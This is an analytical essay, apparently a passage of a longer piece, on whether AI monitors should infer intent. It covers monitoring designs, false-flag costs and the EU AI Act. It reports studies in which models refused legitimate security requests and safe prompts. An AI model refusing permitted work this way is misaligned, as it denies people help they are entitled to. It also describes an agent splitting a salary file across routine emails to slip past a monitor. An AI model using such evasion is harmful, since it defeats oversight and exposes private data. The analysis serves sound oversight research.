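OpenAI monitors some customers' use of its most capable models, but it doesn't routinely send flagged cases from that monitoring to its own human reviewers. NDTV Profit reports that the system can instead pause the conversation, where possible, and give the user information to review. Companies can also have alerts sent to their own security teams, who would then have to gather the missing evidence themselves.

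Careful investigation can't fully correct a biased first stage. Imagine 1,000 emails from employees who have complained about a promotion and 1,000 from employees who haven't, with ten leaks in each group. A classifier that treats complaints as suspicious sends investigators 40% of the emails from the first group and 10% from the second, but within each group it is no better than chance at finding leaks. Even if the investigators make no mistakes, they will confirm an average of four leaks from the first group and one from the second.

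Judging by the confirmed cases, people who complain leak four times as often as people who don't, although the true rates are equal. If the operator trains the next classifier on those cases and treats every other email as harmless, the classifier will learn the same bias, even though investigators have checked those cases. Investigating a random sample of all the emails, regardless of score, would eventually reveal the equal rates, but the sample would have to be large because only one email in a hundred is a leak.

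## When should a monitor infer intent?

Monitor instructions, trimmed records, training and classifiers can all make a monitor infer less about intent, but operators don't always want that. Some policies forbid an action only if it has a harmful purpose, and some harm becomes visible only when someone asks where a series of steps is leading. But text is poor evidence of motive, and a wrong accusation can lead to someone losing their job. In most cases, the monitor should establish what happened and whether anyone authorised it, then collect any evidence of purpose for a person to judge. How strictly an operator needs to follow this approach depends on the consequences of a flag.

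### The case for inferring intent

OpenAI gives vetted security professionals fuller access to its models through a programme now called Daybreak. The policy in OpenAI's help page *Trusted Access for Cyber* bans "dual-use" activities, which can serve defence or attack, when someone has malicious intent, lacks proper authorisation, or exceeds their authorisation. A monitor that can't consider purpose can apply only the parts about authorisation, so it would miss a security engineer who scans systems with permission but plans to sell what she finds.

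A purpose can also connect steps that look harmless individually. Suppose the agent in the salary file example converts the spreadsheet to plain text, splits it into five parts and adds one part to each of five routine emails. A monitor that tries to infer why the agent split the file has a reason to look closely at the emails. *Beyond Context* (Hussain, Salahuddin and Papadimitratos, 2025) cites a monitor for attacks of this kind that detected 93% of them, but only after the pattern had emerged.

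To judge whether the user authorised an action, a monitor also has to infer some of what they wanted. Anthropic describes an agent that tried to share a script for debugging by posting it on GitHub Gist, a site for sharing code. Auto mode should block this because the user may consider the script confidential. If the user never mentioned confidentiality, the monitor has to estimate what they would accept.

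An opponent of inference can reply that most of these cases need better rules. A rule could limit how much salary data leaves the company in a week, whatever the reason. Another could require the user to name any outside site before an agent posts code there. For the engineer who sells her findings, the useful evidence may be outside the text. OpenAI's post *Trusted Access for Cyber* notes that "find vulnerabilities in my code" could come from someone fixing the code or someone planning to attack it, so the company checks people as well as prompts. OpenAI's *Request Daybreak Access* asks for identification and a professional use case, though OpenAI doesn't expect this to prevent all misuse.

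This reply works well for harms that an operator can foresee, but less well for new ones. Hussain and colleagues stress that an attacker needs to find only one approach that the rules miss.

### Do chatbots notice what a user may intend?

Hussain and colleagues argue that AI safety work focuses on explicitly harmful content and neglects what users are trying to do. To test this, they wrote six prompts. In five, the user expresses distress or mentions a personal setback and asks about a place. For example, one user feels "overwhelmed and hopeless" and asks which New York subway stations are deepest. The sixth prompt asks how a fictional character would disguise illegal activity as a legitimate business. Every prompt could be innocent, but answering it might help someone harm themselves or break the law.

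Between July and September 2025, the researchers gave each prompt once to ten chatbot configurations from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and DeepSeek. They recorded only whether the chatbot disclosed the information or refused. They reported that 54 of the 60 responses disclosed it. All six refusals came from Claude Opus 4.1, which refused the same three prompts with and without extended reasoning. The other models typically offered sympathy and then answered the question, often with details of a crisis line.

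DeepSeek wrote in its reasoning trace that the mismatch between the user's mood and the question "could signal concealed self-harm intent", but it still gave the station depths.

The experiment has no harmless control prompts, which is a serious weakness because a model that refused everyone, including tourists asking about observation decks, would have had a perfect score. The results therefore can't show how many innocent people would get less help if chatbots became more suspicious. The coding also treats an answer with a crisis line the same as an answer without one, even though a chatbot can offer one in response to the words "I feel hopeless" without deciding what the user plans to do.

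Opus 4.1's refusals are also hard to interpret. It refused to list tall parking garages for a user who had lost an apartment, but it listed tall bridges for a user who had failed an exam and felt hopeless. Hussain and colleagues present this as sophisticated risk assessment, although they rank the bridge prompt as more severe than the garage prompt. They also attribute the refusals to an "intent-aware architecture", but they used only public chat interfaces and could not see how the model was built.

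These models are more than a year old, and they were answering users rather than monitoring them. The paper shows that many chatbots answered the literal question, but not that a monitor would make fewer mistakes if it inferred intent more often.

### The case against

People with opposite purposes often write the same words. In *Defensive Refusal Bias*, Campbell, Kale and colleagues (2026) studied 2,390 prompts from a competition in which student teams defend live computer systems against professional attackers. All the requests were legitimate, but three models from 2024 refused 12.2% of them. The models refused 30.5% of prompts that contained words such as "exploit" or "payload", and 11.2% of the others.

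The models refused 21.8% of prompts in which students said they had authorisation and 11.6% of the rest. Students may have mentioned authorisation more often when they wanted something risky, so Campbell and colleagues also reworded the prompts to remove the mention. Refusals on the same tasks then fell to 13.7%. The researchers suggest that models may have learned to treat a claim of authorisation as a trick, because attackers often make false ones.

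The study tested assistants rather than monitors and used keyword searches to label both the prompts and the refusals. The models may also have refused because a prompt resembled an attack, without inferring anything about the student. Campbell and colleagues conclude that models should analyse intent more carefully. But if a model treats an honest explanation as a sign of guilt, asking it to do so could make the problem worse.

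Caution can lead a model to refuse safe requests even when nobody mentions permission. In *When LLM Defenses Backfire* (2026), one defence caused a Gemma model to refuse more than half of a set of safe but ambiguous prompts.

A monitor that may always suppose a hidden motive can also explain away any innocent record. Suppose that it thinks a leak has probability $P(L)$ before it reads the agent's closing summary. The summary either mentions the email (*M*) or doesn't. By the rules of probability,

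$$P(L) = P(L \mid M)\,P(M) + P(L \mid \neg M)\,P(\neg M)$$

The probability of a leak before reading the agent's summary is a weighted average of the probabilities after reading a summary that mentions the email and after reading one that leaves it out, so the two later probabilities can't both be higher. If leaving out the email is evidence of a leak, mentioning it must be evidence against one. A monitor breaks this rule if it counts both summaries against the agent, writing "the agent hid the email" when the email is left out and "the agent mentioned the email to look innocent" when it is included.

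An evaluator can check for this with three versions of the same record: one whose summary mentions the email, one whose summary omits it, and one with the summary withheld. If the monitor consistently scores both versions with a summary higher than the one without, it is treating the summary as evidence of guilt whether or not it mentions the email.

A monitor's wrong guesses can harm people even if they are not part of its verdict. Hussain and colleagues want models to infer more, but accept that this would mean analysing users' emotional states and personal circumstances, and that such profiling could lead to discrimination. Models attributed less malice than human readers did in the whistleblower experiment, but a monitor that wrongly accuses someone still harms that person.

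Supporters of inference can answer that people may die if a monitor misses a threat. In June 2025, OpenAI's abuse detection identified a ChatGPT account for "furtherance of violent activities". According to The Independent's *OpenAI employees raised alarm about mass shooting suspect months ago*, OpenAI banned the account but didn't alert the police, because it saw no credible or imminent planning. In February 2026, police named the account's owner as the suspect in a shooting that killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia.

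Financial Express' *The chatbot killer*, citing Wall Street Journal reporting, says about a dozen employees examined the messages and disagreed about whether they suggested a real threat. OpenAI says it has to weigh possible violence against privacy and the distress that police contact can cause when there isn't strong evidence. Bond (2026), in *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety*, reports claims, which OpenAI denies, that the company's global affairs team overruled recommendations to alert police.

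Applying a threshold of "imminent and credible risk" requires judging what someone means to do, so a ban on considering intent would be unworkable here. But the automated system had already brought the conversations to the attention of people, who then made the disputed judgement about intent. A monitor could have flagged descriptions of gun violence without deciding whether the user planned any. To judge OpenAI's decision fairly, we would also need to know how many users wrote similar things and harmed nobody.

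### What happened, was it authorised, and why?

Much of this disagreement becomes easier to settle if the operator asks three separate questions:

| Question | Evidence needed | If the evidence is missing |
|---|---|---|
| What happened? | Messages, tool calls and system logs | Get the logs or report the gap |
| Was it authorised? | The request, the policy and the person's permissions | Block the action or ask someone who can authorise it |
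| Why was it done? | Stated purposes, planning, concealment, and the person's own account | Record the purpose as unknown and let a human decide whether to investigate |

A monitor can usually answer what happened by itself if it has the tool calls or logs.

To decide whether an action is authorised, a monitor needs to interpret only what the user communicated and what the rules allow. Auto mode sometimes infers more consent than a request gives, so an unclear request is a reason to ask the user. Anthropic says that after a block, Claude usually finds a safer way to proceed or asks the user.

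A reviewer of staff messages can often ask the owner of the data whether the transfer had approval, without accusing anyone of theft.

Judging motive takes more evidence than answering the other two questions, and much of that evidence is outside the record. An employee can explain that the outside address belongs to an auditor, and the reviewer can call the auditor to check. A monitor that has only the email can't question the employee or call the auditor. An investigating agent like OpenAI's can collect some of the missing facts, but a person should make the decision before anyone loses a job or an account.

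The exceptions are policies that depend on purpose. If the writer states a purpose, as in the Benadryl example, the monitor can apply the policy itself. If nobody states one, the monitor should return "unknown" and list the passages that support each interpretation, including any that support an innocent one.

Operators can also allow more inference about AI agents than about people, because an agent has no career to lose. Anthropic suggests that monitoring an agent's reasoning could catch one whose actions look harmless but whose reasoning reveals its intent. An inference about intent could still harm the career of the employee who gave the agent its task, so the monitor's output should identify whose intent it describes.

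Leaving the question of motive to a human helps only if the human looks carefully. Claude Code's users accept 93% of the permission prompts they see, and Anthropic warns that people stop paying close attention. Srikumar and Nguyen report that 71% of professionals in security operations centres experience burnout, and that many of the alerts they receive are false. They add that reviewing an agent's decision takes expertise in the field the agent works in, such as banking. If a monitor sends reviewers hundreds of vague suspicions, they may judge motive carelessly, even though it is the question that most needs care.

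### What a false flag costs

Whether a false-positive rate is acceptable depends on what happens after a flag. Let π be the share of cases that are harmful, *t* the share of these that the monitor catches, and *f* its false-positive rate. If a correct flag prevents harm worth *B* and a false flag costs *C*, the monitor breaks even when

$$\pi t B = (1-\pi) f C \quad\Rightarrow\quad f = \frac{\pi t}{1-\pi}\cdot\frac{B}{C}$$

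Take the earlier example, where 1% of cases are harmful and the monitor catches 90% of them. The values of *B/C* below are only illustrations:

| Cost of a false flag | Harm prevented, relative to that cost | Break-even false-positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| The agent has to retry | 20 times as large | 18% |
| A user loses an account until an appeal | 5 times as large | 4.5% |
| An employee loses a job | Equally large | 0.9% |

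These are upper limits rather than targets, because at the break-even rate the monitor does as much harm as good. If only one case in 1,000 were harmful, each limit would be about a tenth as high.

A false block in auto mode usually leads to a single retry. Frequent blocks are more disruptive, because after three in a row or twenty in a session, Claude Code returns to manual approvals, or ends the process if no user is present. A session would reach twenty false blocks after about 240 harmless actions at the first stage's false-positive rate of 8.5%, and after about 5,000 at the full system's rate of 0.4%.

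The same rates look very different when each flag names a person. Suppose an employee sends 1,000 harmless messages a year, and the monitor wrongly flags 0.1% of messages, a quarter of auto mode's rate. If the errors are independent, the chance that the employee gets at least one false flag in a year is

$$1 - 0.999^{1000} \approx 63\%$$

An employer could not realistically open a disciplinary case after every flag. Human review can reduce the harm. If reviewers clear 19 of every 20 false flags and keep all the correct ones, the expected harm from a false flag falls to a twentieth, not counting the reviewers' time. The break-even rate for job losses then rises from 0.9% to about 18%. Reviewers are more likely to be this accurate if the first report describes the transfer and leaves out motive.

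### The EU AI Act and written messages

The EU AI Act defines an emotion recognition system as one that identifies or infers people's "emotions or intentions" from biometric data. Biometric data comes from technical processing of physical or behavioural characteristics, such as a face, voice or way of typing. Since February 2025, the Act has banned AI systems that infer emotions in workplaces and education, except for medical or safety reasons.

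The article that contains the ban mentions emotions but not intentions. The European Commission's *EU Commission guidelines on prohibited AI practices* read the ban as covering both, and Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked 25* treats this as confirmation that it does. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under EU AI Act* says the ban seems to leave intentions out, partly because Recital 44, which explains the ban, doesn't mention them. But the official text in the European Commission's *Recital 44* does refer to inferring "emotions or intentions" from biometric data, which weakens that argument. The guidelines are non-binding, as the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur notes in *Prohibited practices*, so whether the ban covers intentions remains open.

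For monitors that read messages, the requirement for biometric data matters more. The Commission places software that infers emotions from written text outside the ban, and gives the example of analysing an article's tone. That example doesn't mention monitors of staff email, but the same reasoning should apply to them. A monitor that infers from emails that someone plans to resign would therefore fall outside the definition. The ban might cover the same inference made from facial expressions in video calls, which the Future of Privacy Forum gives as an example of inferring an intention at work.

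That difference doesn't make the inference from email any more reliable. The Commission's concerns about emotion recognition include limited reliability, discrimination and the weak position of employees. All of these could also apply to guesses about motive from text.

Products that combine several kinds of data are harder to classify. A monitor that reads chat messages would meet the definition if it also inferred intentions from typing rhythm or tone of voice. The Future of Privacy Forum finds it unclear whether the ban covers a tool that mainly transcribes meetings but can also infer emotions or intentions. An employer could not easily use the safety exception to justify monitoring for leaks, because the guidelines limit it to protecting life and health and exclude protecting property or preventing fraud.

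A monitor outside the ban may still break data protection law. In a 2022 case, Hungary's data protection authority treated a bank's voice recordings as ordinary personal data but still ordered the bank to stop analysing emotions in them. Messages from named employees are also personal data, so a regulator could object to a monitor that infers the employees' motives, even though it analyses only text.
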